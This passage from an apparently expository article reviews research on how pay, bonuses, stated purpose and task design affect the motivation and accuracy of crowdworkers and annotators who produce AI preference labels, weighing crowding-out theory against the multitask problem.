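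They would also agree on some of the remedies. In 2024, the Alphabet Workers Union negotiated a contract for Google Help workers at Accenture that bans software for monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements. The ban protects workers from intrusive management and removes surveillance that, according to cognitive evaluation theory, should weaken their interest in the work.

Labour groups and the psychologists differ most over money. Labour groups want higher wages, as well as pay for training and for time spent looking for work. Self-determination theory gives little reason to expect a higher fee per task to make the work more interesting. A marketplace that followed only the psychologists' advice could give annotators more choice, explain every rejected task and still pay $15 an hour. Its annotators might feel more competent and autonomous but still need a second job, as more than half of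 the workers in the survey did.

Labour groups and self-determination theorists could also disagree about how to make evaluation clearer. Labour groups want companies to state their standards openly. Self-determination theorists would add that the way a company uses a standard matters. GlobalLogic expected one worker in Texas to be 97% accurate, but the guidelines did not cover many of the answers the worker had to rate. Better guidelines would satisfy both sides. But if the company then removed everyone who scored below 97%, the work would feel more controlled, even though the standard was clear.

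To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to study annotators who are paid per task but have secure projects, realistic deadlines, good wages and a fair way to appeal. If poor working conditions make annotators careless, these annotators should work carefully. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that the fee will still weaken their interest, and they may then stop looking up doses that no reviewer is likely to check.

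## Whether paid annotators have intrinsic motivation to lose

Pay can only weaken an annotator's interest in getting the dose right if they had any to begin with. The students in Deci's first experiment clearly were interested in his puzzles, since they spent about half their break on them before he offered any money. Few people would spend that much of a break comparing two chatbot answers about car insurance.

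### The selection argument

Nearly everyone on an annotation marketplace is there to earn money. Anyone who enjoys comparing chatbots can do it on a public website without passing a qualifying test, so marketplaces probably attract people who would not do the work for nothing. If so, annotators lack the interest that participants in the laboratory experiments had at the start, and pay has nothing to crowd out. A sceptic can argue this while accepting cognitive evaluation theory, because Deci and colleagues themselves found that rewards did not significantly reduce interest in dull tasks.

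But people who need money still choose between ways of earning it. Suppose someone could earn $20 an hour in a shop and takes annotation work at $18. They must get something from annotation worth at least $2 an hour to them, such as interest in the work or the freedom to do it at home. If annotation paid $30, they might take it even if they disliked it. Low pay therefore tends to select people who like something about the work, provided they have other options, since someone with no other offer might take the $18 job even if they hated it.

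Annotators' interest is also hard to study because marketplaces pay them from the first task. Deci compared his students' behavior before and after he paid them, but annotators have no unpaid period to serve as a baseline. Researchers have mostly asked crowdworkers about their motives instead.

### What crowdworkers say about their motives

In *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2017) built the Multidimensional Crowdworker Motivation Scale, a questionnaire based on the types of motivation in self-determination theory. Workers rate 18 possible reasons for putting effort into tasks on CrowdFlower, a platform that typically paid a few cents for jobs such as tagging images or checking addresses. There are three reasons for each of six motives, and workers rate each reason from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The scale splits external regulation into money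 and other people's expectations. It leaves out integrated regulation, which researchers have struggled to separate statistically from personal goals and interest.

The researchers first tested each of two questionnaires written for ordinary jobs on more than 400 American crowdworkers, but the answers did not group together as the theory predicts. Questions about job security, for example, worked badly on a platform where a worker may deal with a client for only a few minutes. The researchers then tested 44 candidate questions on workers in the United States, Spain and India, and kept the 18 that best separated the six motives.

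In late 2016, researchers collected 900 responses from each of ten countries. The answers fitted the six motives well in most countries and acceptably in Mexico and Indonesia. Workers in different countries understood the questions similarly enough for the researchers to compare averages between countries.

| Reason for putting in effort | All ten countries | High income | Upper middle income | Lower middle income |
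|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 5.99 | 5.75 | 6.08 | 6.06 |
| Interest or enjoyment | 5.62 | 5.22 | 5.78 | 5.87 |
| Personal goals | 4.27 | 3.61 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Other people's expectations | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| Guilt or self-worth | 2.25 | 1.92 | 2.57 | 2.30 |
| No good reason | 1.82 | 2.12 | 1.75 | 1.71 |

The income groups contain three countries each and exclude Venezuela, where a black market in dollars made CrowdFlower's pay unusually valuable. Money was the highest-rated motive in every country, and enjoyment was rated almost as high. On this scale, 5 means "strongly" and 6 means "very strongly", so these workers reported plenty of interest that they could lose.

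One reason to doubt that account is that the averages leave out the workers whose motives matter most for explaining careless labels. The researchers discarded 35% of the responses because people failed attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular number. Some of those people may have had poor English, but others were presumably careless.

People may also give the answers they think sound best. Posch and colleagues cite an experiment on MTurk workers by Judd Antin and Aaron Shaw. American workers overstated all four motives it covered, including fun, while Indian workers understated fun.

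Workers who cared more about money also tended to report more enjoyment (*r* = 0.31). If money simply drove out interest, the correlation should have been negative. Some workers may have agreed with questionnaire statements regardless of their content, but that cannot fully explain the result, because those who reported more enjoyment were less likely to say they had no good reason to try (*r* = −0.43).

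Enjoyment was only weakly correlated with effort. Workers who reported more of it took slightly longer over the survey (*r* = 0.15) and wrote slightly longer answers to an open question (*r* = 0.10). Enjoyment explains about 2% of the variation in time, and people may also take longer because they read slowly. The correlations for money were even weaker, at 0.04 and 0.06.

The questions about personal goals covered topics such as career plans and lifestyle. Workers who scored high on them wrote that they wanted to be their own boss or improve their English. An annotator could have such goals without caring whether the labels were right, so these scores are weak evidence of belief in the purpose of the work.

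### Workers who do not think of it as work

Many British crowdworkers earn so little that money cannot fully explain why they do it. Muldoon and Apostolidis (2023), in *‘Neither work nor leisure’*, surveyed 1,189 people on Prolific, Clickworker and MTurk, and interviewed 17 of them. In the survey, 95% earned less than the minimum wage and almost two-thirds earned less than £4 an hour. Nine in ten worked under ten hours a week, and only 13% relied on the platforms as their main source of income. Yet 59% were satisfied or very satisfied.

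Most interviewees did not consider the tasks "real" work. One compared doing them to going on Facebook. An engineer with a well-paid job did them out of curiosity and had enjoyed learning how companies market glasses. A semi-retired interviewee who enjoyed them less said, "I certainly wouldn't be doing it if I wasn't getting paid", but did not think of it as a job either.

The interviews suggest that the work only partly met people's needs for autonomy and competence. People liked choosing when to work, but often used that freedom to fill every spare minute with something productive, which Muldoon and Apostolidis see as a limited form of autonomy. Some felt useful or enjoyed an intellectual challenge, but many found the tasks repetitive and resented the unpaid time they spent looking for work or starting surveys they turned out to be ineligible for.

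These people are more like Deci's students than the selection argument implies, because they do the tasks partly for fun and don't depend on the money. If the overjustification account is right, very low pay could protect their interest, since £3 an hour is too little to explain why they spend an evening on surveys.

Prolific workers differ from people who annotate for a living. Prolific mainly offers surveys, and giving an opinion about glasses takes less patience than checking the facts in a long chatbot answer. Satisfaction was lower among people who worked longer hours or relied on the income. The interviews included nobody from MTurk, whose workers were the least satisfied, because MTurk does not let workers give out their email addresses.

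### Designing labelling to be more interesting

If annotators have some interest in the work, a better-designed task should be able to increase it. Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024), in *Paintings, Not Noise*, tested this by changing the order of a labelling task on MTurk. Workers answered four questions about each of 44 car advertisements, on whether it conveyed human relationships, social status, joy, and freedom or mobility. One group answered a single question for all the advertisements before starting the next. Another answered all four questions about one advertisement before moving on, and a third got everything in random order. Each worker received a flat $9.15 for about an hour.

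The analysis covered 176 people. Average interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 in the group that took one question at a time, 0.67 in the group that took one advertisement at a time and 0.63 in the random group. These differences were not statistically significant. The averages suggest that people can find some interest in labelling car advertisements for a flat fee. Workers who found the task more varied also reported more autonomy, and those who reported more autonomy also reported more interest and less boredom.

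Greater interest did not lead to better work, as all three groups gave correct labels about 85% of the time. The group that took one advertisement at a time produced about 15% more correct labels per minute than the random group, but only because it worked faster. Its members may have saved time by not having to study a new picture for every question. Knaeble and colleagues suggest that an hour was too short for interest to affect performance. The groups also differed so little in interest that any effect on accuracy would have been hard to detect.

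Kaveti and Akbar (2020), in *Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance*, asked MTurk workers to draw boxes around rockfish, starfish and sponges in underwater photographs. Workers in one batch received only basic instructions. Those in a second batch also took a practice test, meant to make them feel more competent, and read about how their labels would help protect marine life. Workers in the second batch drew more accurate boxes, made fewer errors and reported more enjoyment.

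However, the practice test also taught people how to do the task and excluded anyone who scored too low. Either effect could have improved the labels without changing anyone's motivation. The researchers also published the two batches separately and did not randomly assign workers to them, so different kinds of people may have chosen each one. Because the second batch included both the test and the explanation, the results can't be used to separate the effect of knowing the purpose from the effect of the test. A separate experiment on meaningful framing tested the effect of purpose more directly.

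Both studies suggest that paid annotators can have some interest in their tasks. Neither study varied how workers were paid, so they cannot establish whether a fee reduces that interest.

### Volunteers and paid workers on the same task

If pay makes people careless, volunteers should do better work than paid workers. *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) found that they did on Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023, the researchers, who run Drafty, hired 115 people from Prolific to add professors to it. They then checked samples of about 340 paid and 340 unpaid edits by hand. The unpaid edits were 96% accurate and the paid ones 76%.

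| Information | Accuracy of unpaid edits | Accuracy of paid edits |
|---|---|---|
| University | 98% | 98% |
| Year the professor joined | 94% | 50% |
| Research area | 96% | 63% |
| Source of bachelor's degree | 87% | 78% |
| Source of doctorate | 98% | 79% |

The paid workers did as well as the volunteers when the answer was obvious because their instructions named the university. They did much worse when they had to search for a date or understand the field. They sometimes gave the wrong year from a professor's web page, which could be a sign of haste. They also confused artificial intelligence with machine learning, which is more likely to reflect a lack of expertise. The volunteers knew more about computer science and were more interested in it, rating their interest at 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with about 2.9 for the paid workers.

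The two groups also had different tasks. Paid workers had to add a whole row about a professor they had probably never heard of, whereas volunteers could correct a single detail they already knew. Expertise and the choice of task could therefore explain much of the gap, even if pay had no effect on how careful anyone was.

Comparing the Prolific workers by pay is a little more informative. Accuracy was 79% at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers asked people why they did paid crowdwork, 31% of answers from the $8 group mentioned an intrinsic motive, a category that included helping others, compared with 7% from the $16 group. Higher pay may have crowded out intrinsic motives, but workers chose which job to accept, so the better-paid job may instead have attracted people who cared more about money.

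Wallace and colleagues also estimated how much pay people would give up to do interesting work. They asked 121 volunteers and paid workers to choose between pairs of imaginary tasks that differed in pay, length, difficulty and other features. The paid workers would have given up about $3.23 an hour to make a boring $16-an-hour task interesting, while the volunteers would have given up the whole $16.

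By this estimate, the average paid worker values interest in a task at about a fifth of their pay, or 54 cents for a ten-minute comparison. The annotator in the earlier example gained 75 cents by not looking up the dose, so someone with only 54 cents' worth of interest would have skipped the search even before pay weakened that interest. The comparison is rough, because people may like interesting tasks without wanting to check facts, and some will value interest far more than the average. But it suggests that many paid workers have some interest in their tasks, though too little to affect how careful they are.

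The same estimates provide some evidence against crowding out. For a $12 task, making the work interesting was worth $4.08 an hour to workers in the $16 group and $1.90 to those in the $8 group. If higher pay had weakened people's interest, the better-paid group should have valued an interesting task less.

How people are paid can matter as much as whether they are paid. In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) compared volunteers with MTurk workers, who were paid under several schemes, on the same difficult citizen-science task. They found that a buyer could use financial incentives to trade quality for speed. Paid workers may therefore look careless beside volunteers under one scheme but not another, even though they came for the money under both.

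The quality of volunteers' work also depends on which volunteers take part. In *Research as Leisure*, a field experiment on a large crowd-science platform, the researchers told some volunteers more about the value of their contribution. Fewer people took part, but the quality of contributions rose, probably because the information helped people choose tasks that suited them. A marketplace might get a similar improvement by describing its projects more fully, even if no annotator became more interested in the work.

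### Volunteers who compare chatbots

Some preference data comes from unpaid people, who resemble Deci's students much more closely than marketplace workers do. In 2023, thousands of volunteers wrote and ranked chatbot answers for OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between answers from two unnamed models, and paying them for each vote could crowd out whatever motive brought them there.

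That motive may not be interest in comparing answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can use powerful models for free, and some may vote mainly to find out which models they were talking to. Others may want to help build better AI. Such motives are common in citizen science, at least. *Galaxy Zoo* (Raddick, Bracey and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of nearly 11,000 people who classified galaxies for astronomers, whose main reason was a wish to contribute to research. Self-determination theory would call this identified regulation, while most of the laboratory experiments on pay tested enjoyment.

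A website could test the theory by offering a random half of its regular visitors ten cents per vote for a month. The theory predicts that after the payments stopped, those visitors would vote less often than the ones who had never been paid. The test would need to include only people who already used the site, because the offer would also attract newcomers who wanted the money. If regular visitors voted less, the site could lose many of its votes, since a small group of regulars often does most of the work in volunteer projects.

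Unpaid votes are not necessarily more careful, however. Chatbot Arena's visitors seem to favour longer answers about as much as PRISM's paid participants do. Although people who vote for fun have no financial reason to rush, they may stop reading an answer that bores them.

### Which annotators have interest to lose

People who do repetitive labelling because they need the income seem least likely to find it interesting. They may still take pride in accurate work or feel goodwill towards a fair employer, and pay or control could weaken those motives too. But if they never cared which of two product descriptions reads better, losing interest cannot explain why they skim.

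Professionals who judge answers in their own field are more likely to have intrinsic motivation to lose. A doctor may be curious about why a model recommended the wrong drug, and one former journalist had fun with the models before Mercor halted her project. How strongly their choice to annotate suggests interest in the work depends on their alternatives. A lawyer who could earn $250 an hour from clients but spends a few evenings a month annotating for $100 probably likes something about it, while one who has just lost a job may just need the money.

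Asking annotators about their motives would not show whether pay had changed them. An annotator who rates their enjoyment at 5 out of 7 might have given a 6, or the same 5, if the work had been unpaid. One who reports no interest may have lost it after months of piecework or may never have had any. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to vary the pay and measure annotators' interest from their first day.

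Volunteers therefore most clearly have intrinsic motivation that payment could crowd out. People who do small tasks in their spare time and experts who chose the work over other good options probably have it too. It is doubtful that people who label dull items to pay the rent do. This makes crowding out a larger potential problem for expert labels than for simple ones, because experts have more interest to lose and their mistakes are harder to catch with golden questions.

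## What experiments show about pay and care while pay continues

If pay weakens annotators' interest, their labels might get worse even while they are still being paid. Experiments on general crowdworkers come closest to testing this. Researchers randomly assigned people on MTurk or Prolific to different kinds of pay, or gave them different reasons to do the work, and measured quality while pay continued.

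Work quality alone is an imprecise measure of any loss of interest, though, because it also reflects the incentive. If accuracy stays flat when pay rises, the money may have had no effect, or the incentive may have offset a loss of interest. To detect the loss separately, researchers need to know who was interested at the start, or vary something besides pay that only interested or committed people would respond to.

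### Higher pay for the same task

In two experiments published in 2009, Mason and Watts paid MTurk workers different amounts to sort images or solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more. Mason and Watts call this anchoring, meaning that workers used the rate offered to judge what the job was worth, so those paid more felt no more motivated than those paid less.

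Anchoring explains why quality stayed flat without assuming any loss of interest, and it fits what the workers said about the value of the job. Crowding out could also have produced this result, if lost interest had cancelled the benefit of the extra money.

The method of payment mattered more than the amount. Workers who had to complete a set quota to get paid did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate. Cognitive evaluation theory does not readily explain this, since a quota seems at least as controlling as a fee for each piece.

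*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found signs of anchoring in bonuses too. The size of a bonus for good work made no difference by itself. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, they worked harder and did better on the second if the bonus had gone up, and the opposite happened if it had gone down. Annotators whose rate changes mid-project may react the same way, comparing the new rate with the old one.

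However, higher flat pay did improve quality in one large experiment. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get another dollar whatever they did. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who got only the 50 cents.

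Gratitude for the surprise might explain this, as it seemed to in Gilchrist and colleagues' experiment with data-entry workers. Ho and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which people decided whether the two images in a pair were identical. Some were offered $1.50 before they accepted the job, while others accepted 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar. Both groups did better than people who received only 50 cents, and the surprise made no significant difference.

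Ho and colleagues think workers were afraid of having their work rejected. A buyer on MTurk can refuse to pay for poor work, so a higher fee gives workers more to lose. In the proofreading experiment, the researchers promised some workers payment as long as they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

That result doesn't fit cognitive evaluation theory well. A guarantee loosens the buyer's control, so workers' interest in the work, and any care that depends on it, should have stayed the same or increased. Perhaps the wording suggested that one mistake was enough. But at least some of the other group's care probably came from fear of losing the fee, and a marketplace that guaranteed payment to protect annotators' interest in the work could lose that care.

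### Pay combined with a purpose

A better test for crowding out varies both pay and the stated purpose of the work. If money reduces people's wish to help, telling them their work serves a good cause should make less difference when pay is higher.

In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) tested on MTurk whether presenting a task as a way of helping others would improve the quality of the work where higher pay would not. They expected that it would, and their results supported this. They also found that pay and purpose reinforced each other, the opposite of what crowding out predicts.

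This is among the most direct evidence against crowding out in paid crowdwork, because the experiment could have detected it. But wanting to help differs from enjoying the task, and pay could make people less curious about the task without weakening their belief in the cause.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the effect of purpose on a larger scale. They hired 2,471 MTurk workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second and so on, down to a minimum of 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

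One group heard that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, who thanked them for their work. Another group marked the same cells but knew them only as "objects of interest". A third group also knew the cells only as "objects of interest" and was warned that the researchers would not keep their labels.

| Result | Labels discarded | No purpose given | Helping cancer researchers |
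|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who labelled at least one image | 72.3% | 76.2% | 80.6% |
| Workers who labelled five or more | 34.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 88.3% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 61.4% | 65.1% | 67.6% |

The quality scores average each worker's results, but Chandler and Kapelner also analysed every image separately and allowed for differences between the two countries. In this analysis, knowing the purpose raised quality on the stricter measure by only 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while knowing that the labels would be thrown away lowered it by 7.2 points. People therefore did more work when they knew its purpose, and worked less carefully when they knew the labels would be thrown away.

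Every group had the same pay, so the experiment cannot show whether pay crowds out other motives, but it does suggest that these workers had some. Anyone who believed the warning had little to gain from accuracy, yet the warned group still marked 88% of cells within five pixels of the centre. Some may not have taken the warning seriously, since in a survey afterwards they rated the task as no less meaningful than did the group that knew nothing about its purpose. The least willing workers had also already left, which would make those who remained look more careful.

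*Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) reports a randomised trial in which unpaid contributors to a science project received information about either its mission or the work it required. Both kinds of information made them more accurate, and they completed fewer items in the same total time. Chandler and Kapelner's workers, by contrast, earned money for every extra image. Per-item pay may have led them to put their enthusiasm into doing more images, though the tasks and the people also differed.

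Ho and colleagues recruited only Americans, and money may matter more or less in other countries. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig examined this among MTurk workers in the United States and India in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (2015). Chandler and Kapelner expected Indian workers to respond less to a purpose than Americans because, in an earlier survey, 27% of Indian workers relied on MTurk as their main source of income, compared with 14% of Americans. They found no such difference in how the two groups responded.

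Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues, in *Motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures*, compared how hard people in six countries worked for money and for psychological reasons such as helping or competing with others. Money's advantage over psychological reasons was larger in the United States and the United Kingdom than in countries such as China, India and Mexico. Marketplaces that recruit annotators worldwide may therefore gain less effort from extra pay, and more from a stated purpose, than experiments on Americans suggest.

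### Bonuses for accuracy

A buyer can pay extra for good work rather than pay more for the same work. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared this with many other ways of motivating MTurk workers on a rating task. The researchers told some workers that somebody would review their answers and appealed to others to do the right thing. Other workers were offered future jobs or bonuses for accuracy, or faced penalties for disagreeing with other workers.

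Workers with no special incentive got an average of 2.08 answers right. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the two best schemes, the penalty for disagreement and the "Bayesian truth serum", each raised this average by almost half an answer, or a little under 25%, while social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. The Bayesian truth serum asks people to predict how others will answer and favours answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

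With so many schemes tested, one or two could have stood out by chance. The plain accuracy bonus was also only 3 cents on top of 30, so its failure is weak evidence against bonuses in general. Penalties for disagreement would work badly for preference labels, because they would punish careful annotators with unusual tastes and miss shortcuts that several annotators share.

Ho and colleagues tried bigger bonuses on four tasks. The base payment was 50 cents and the bonus was $1.

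| Task | Standard for the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 75% of the mistakes other workers found | Yes | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Comparing images | 80% of pairs correct | Yes | More pairs correct than under any flat payment |
| Copying out handwriting | 90% of words correct | No | No significant difference |
| Transcribing accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | No | No significant difference |

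In the proofreading task, the bonus improved quality as much as giving everyone the extra dollar. Fewer than half the workers earned it, so the average payment was $0.97 instead of $1.50. In further tests, a bonus of 5 cents did not help. Neither did a bonus that required workers to find every mistake that others had found, perhaps because some gave up.

The researchers concluded that a bonus can help only if people can improve their answers by trying harder. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, and workers got 95.2% of words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. On the speech recordings, workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of words right, but those who spent more time did no better, presumably because they could not make out the words however often they listened.

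Ho and colleagues describe a worker's choice with a formula. A worker picks a level of quality, *q*, that makes the following as large as possible:

*U*(*q*) = *p* × P(paid | *q*) + *b* × P(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus, and each P is the worker's estimate of the chance of getting that payment for work of quality *q*. The last term, *c*(*q*), is the time and effort the work takes, less any enjoyment the worker gets from it.

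Suppose a second reading of an article raises a proofreader's chance of a $1 bonus from 40% to 60%. The second reading is worth 20 cents, so a proofreader willing to do it for 15 cents will do it. With a 5-cent bonus, it would be worth only 1 cent. In transcribing unclear speech, if a second attempt raised the chance by 2 percentage points, that attempt would be worth only 2 cents even with the $1 bonus.

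Crowding out would raise *c*(*q*). If the bonus made proofreading feel like a chore and raised the cost of the second reading from 15 cents to 25, the proofreader would stop after one reading, even with a dollar on offer. Ho and colleagues did not measure enjoyment, so they cannot rule out a smaller rise. But in the first two tasks, any loss of interest was too small to cancel the benefit of the bonus.

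The two tasks where the bonus did not improve the answers are no evidence of crowding out, and only weak evidence against it. If trying harder does not improve the answers on a task, trying slightly less hard may not make them worse.

A buyer can check for this before offering a bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed fee and seeing whether people who take longer do better work. The pilot is only a rough guide, since people who take longer may also differ in skill or in how seriously they take the job.

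Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested an accuracy bonus on work closer to AI training. They asked 307 people on Prolific to decide whether the building entrance in each of 100 images was free of barriers for wheelchair users. Some received a vague standard that the entrance had to be accessible without another person's help. Others received detailed rules about steps, doorsteps, ramps and handrails, or an incomplete version of those rules. Half the participants could earn £3 on top of the £4.50 base payment if they got at least eight of ten randomly chosen images right.

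Full rules improved accuracy much more than the bonus did. Annotators with full rules were 85.6% accurate, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the vague standard, so full rules raised accuracy by 14% over the standard. The bonus raised it from 78.2% to 80.1%, an increase that Laux and colleagues give as 3%. Annotators with both full rules and a bonus were the most accurate, at 87.5% according to the paper's abstract and 86.7% according to its main text.

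The bonus had a significant effect only among annotators who had the full rules. They were also the only group in which people who took longer were more accurate. Both findings fit Ho and colleagues' condition, since an annotator who doesn't know that a ramp needs a handrail can't find out by looking at the photograph for longer. But each group was fairly small, so the lack of a significant effect in the other two does not prove that the bonus worked less well there.

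This bonus was likely to have only a small effect. If every image is equally difficult, someone who is 78.2% accurate has about a 62% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Raising their accuracy to 80.1% raises that chance to about 68%, which adds roughly 17p to their expected pay. Annotators offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, or just over a minute more on the whole set.

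Laux and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people had little interest in labelling entrances, so a bonus could not reduce that interest much. People spent longer on the task when they could earn the bonus, which suggests that they took more care, but the experiment does not show whether a more interesting task would have produced a different result. The researchers also judged accuracy by the rules they had given one group, which gave that group an advantage. Some of the "errors" under the vague standard may have been reasonable opinions about accessibility.

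*Payment schemes in online labour markets* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers did ask workers about their motives first. The 465 American MTurk workers added two-digit numbers in two rounds of two and a half minutes and received $1 for the job. In the second round, most could also earn 1, 5, 10 or 15 cents for each correct answer, while a comparison group had no bonus. About 40% had said they took part for fun, to develop their skills or to contribute to the crowd, and the researchers classed them as intrinsically motivated. The other 60% did such work as a full-time or part-time job.

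The bonus helped the first group more, and their performance rose by about 3%, although it should have helped them less if a bonus crowds out interest. The article argues that immediate rewards increase intrinsic motivation, but it also concludes that its results confirm crowding out. The conclusion about crowding out does not follow from the bonus results.

This is evidence against crowding out, but not strong evidence. The article gives conflicting accounts of whether the intrinsically motivated workers did worse than the others in the first round. Its definition of intrinsic motivation also includes people who wanted to improve their skills, who would count as extrinsically motivated under self-determination theory. And because the bonus depended on correct answers, workers could not increase it by being careless.

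### When per-task pay rewards speed

Per-task pay lets people earn more by being careless, as long as the checks miss it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when a job has two parts and pay depends on only one, workers will shift their effort towards the part that pays. Economists call this the multitask problem. An annotator paid for each comparison, for example, has a reason to read less and compare more.

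It can look exactly like crowding out, even without any loss of interest. In the earlier example, an annotator on a $5 task gained 75 cents by skipping a two-minute search for a medicine's dose. If they value knowing the right dose at 80 cents, they will look it up.

Now suppose the marketplace doubles the fee to $10 and offers as many tasks as the annotator wants. Two minutes are worth $2, and the expected loss from rejection is 50 cents, so the annotator gains $1.50 by skipping the search. That is more than the 80 cents at which they still value the right answer, so they stop looking up doses. Anyone who saw only the pay and the labels would conclude that higher pay had destroyed the annotator's interest.

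Ho and colleagues' experiments could not have produced this effect, because each worker could do a given type of task only once, so workers who finished quickly could not spend the time saved on another task at the same high rate. Their finding that higher flat pay improves quality may therefore not hold in a marketplace with a long queue of tasks.

Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues (2019), in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, tested directly for the multitask problem. They recruited 2,700 experienced American workers on MTurk to type out fragments of an old Latin text for ten minutes. Everyone received $2. Some also earned 1 or 5 cents per fragment, whether or not they had copied it correctly, so the obvious way for them to earn more was to type faster and less accurately.

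The piece rates raised average output by about 6% from 22.2 fragments, and the 1-cent rate worked as well as the 5-cent one. Accuracy did not change. Across all groups, the average error score was about 1.8%, or roughly one wrong character in each 50-character fragment. People who typed more fragments made slightly fewer errors.

Fest and colleagues also tested whether workers typed carefully for fear of having their work rejected. They hired another 400 people on piece rates and told them that approval was automatic and that nobody would look for typing errors before paying the bonus. These workers were no more willing to trade accuracy for speed. The researchers suggest that online workers take some pride in doing a decent job.

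This counts against crowding out as well as the multitask problem. If pride or interest kept workers accurate and piece rates weakened it, the workers on piece rates should have made more errors than those on the flat fee, especially once they knew that nobody was checking. But copying text offers few shortcuts, because a typist who skips a line has nothing to submit. An annotator can submit a plausible choice without reading a 1,000-word comparison. The workers also had approval ratings of at least 98%, so they may have been unusually conscientious.

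Fest and colleagues also tried to motivate some workers with messages. Telling workers they had proved successful and diligent reduced their output by 5% and did not improve accuracy. Asking for at least 25 fragments had no overall effect on output, but it seemed to cancel the benefit of piece rates. Self-determination theorists might say that the target made people feel controlled. However, the workers did not make more errors, so any effect was on speed, not care.

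The multitask problem does appear in other kinds of work. Fest and colleagues cite a 2013 field study of Chinese factory workers by Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka that strongly supports the theory. Hong and colleagues think their result differed from others because the employer could not observe quality. A close preference comparison is more like the factory work than the typing task in this respect, since even an expert may be unable to tell whether the annotator read both answers.

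Researchers could separate the multitask problem from crowding out by removing the reward for speed while keeping the fee for each task. For example, they might release one comparison every ten minutes, so that finishing early would not bring the next fee sooner. They could also move everyone to the same hourly contract after a few months and see whether the annotators who had been paid per task were still less careful. The table adds these steps to the long experiment described earlier, in which some annotators start on per-task pay and others on a fixed wage.

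| Situation | If speed is the only cause | If lost interest is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task annotators can take new tasks as fast as they like | They are less careful than those on a fixed wage | They are less careful than those on a fixed wage |
| Per-task annotators get one task every ten minutes | Both groups are equally careful | They are still less careful |
| Everyone moves to the same hourly contract | Both groups are equally careful | Those who had per-task pay are still less careful |

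The comparison in the first row is the easiest for a marketplace to make from its own records, but it cannot separate the two causes. Even the last row has a complication, because annotators who have spent months skimming may keep doing it out of habit. If habit were the cause, annotators who had never enjoyed the work should recover as slowly as those who had.

### From simple tasks to preference labels

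Most of these experiments used tasks with answers that the researchers could check, such as misspelt words and the positions of cells. Some preference comparisons are like this. If one of two answers gives the wrong dose, an annotator who looks it up will make a better choice, so an accuracy bonus could help and a loss of interest could do harm. But another ten minutes of reading may not change the choice when both answers are correct and differ only in style. By Ho and colleagues' reasoning, a bonus would then make the label cost more without improving it much.

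Better instructions may help with preference labels, as they did with the entrances. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of collecting human preference labels for a reward model. When annotators also saw guidelines and a description of what a good answer would need, the reward model's score rose by 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and advanced language models, it rose by 3.2 points. The same annotators worked under all the conditions, so differences between people cannot explain the improvement. The comparison did not involve pay, but it suggests that some annotators label poorly because they lack the guidance or tools to judge well, and that a bonus would not help them.

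The workers in the older experiments were also already quite careful, which may no longer be a safe assumption. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several, and discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor quality. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, while local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate. The researchers had recruited the students carefully, so their better work is not evidence that higher pay makes people careful. But where more than half of the workers do unusable work, pay could change quality far more than it could among typists who got 98% of characters right.

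No published experiment appears to have randomly varied pay for preference labels. Liu and colleagues made everyone the same pay offer in their golden-question experiment. Their other paper, on contracts for preference annotators, uses real preference data alongside a mathematical model but doesn't compare how people behave under different contracts.

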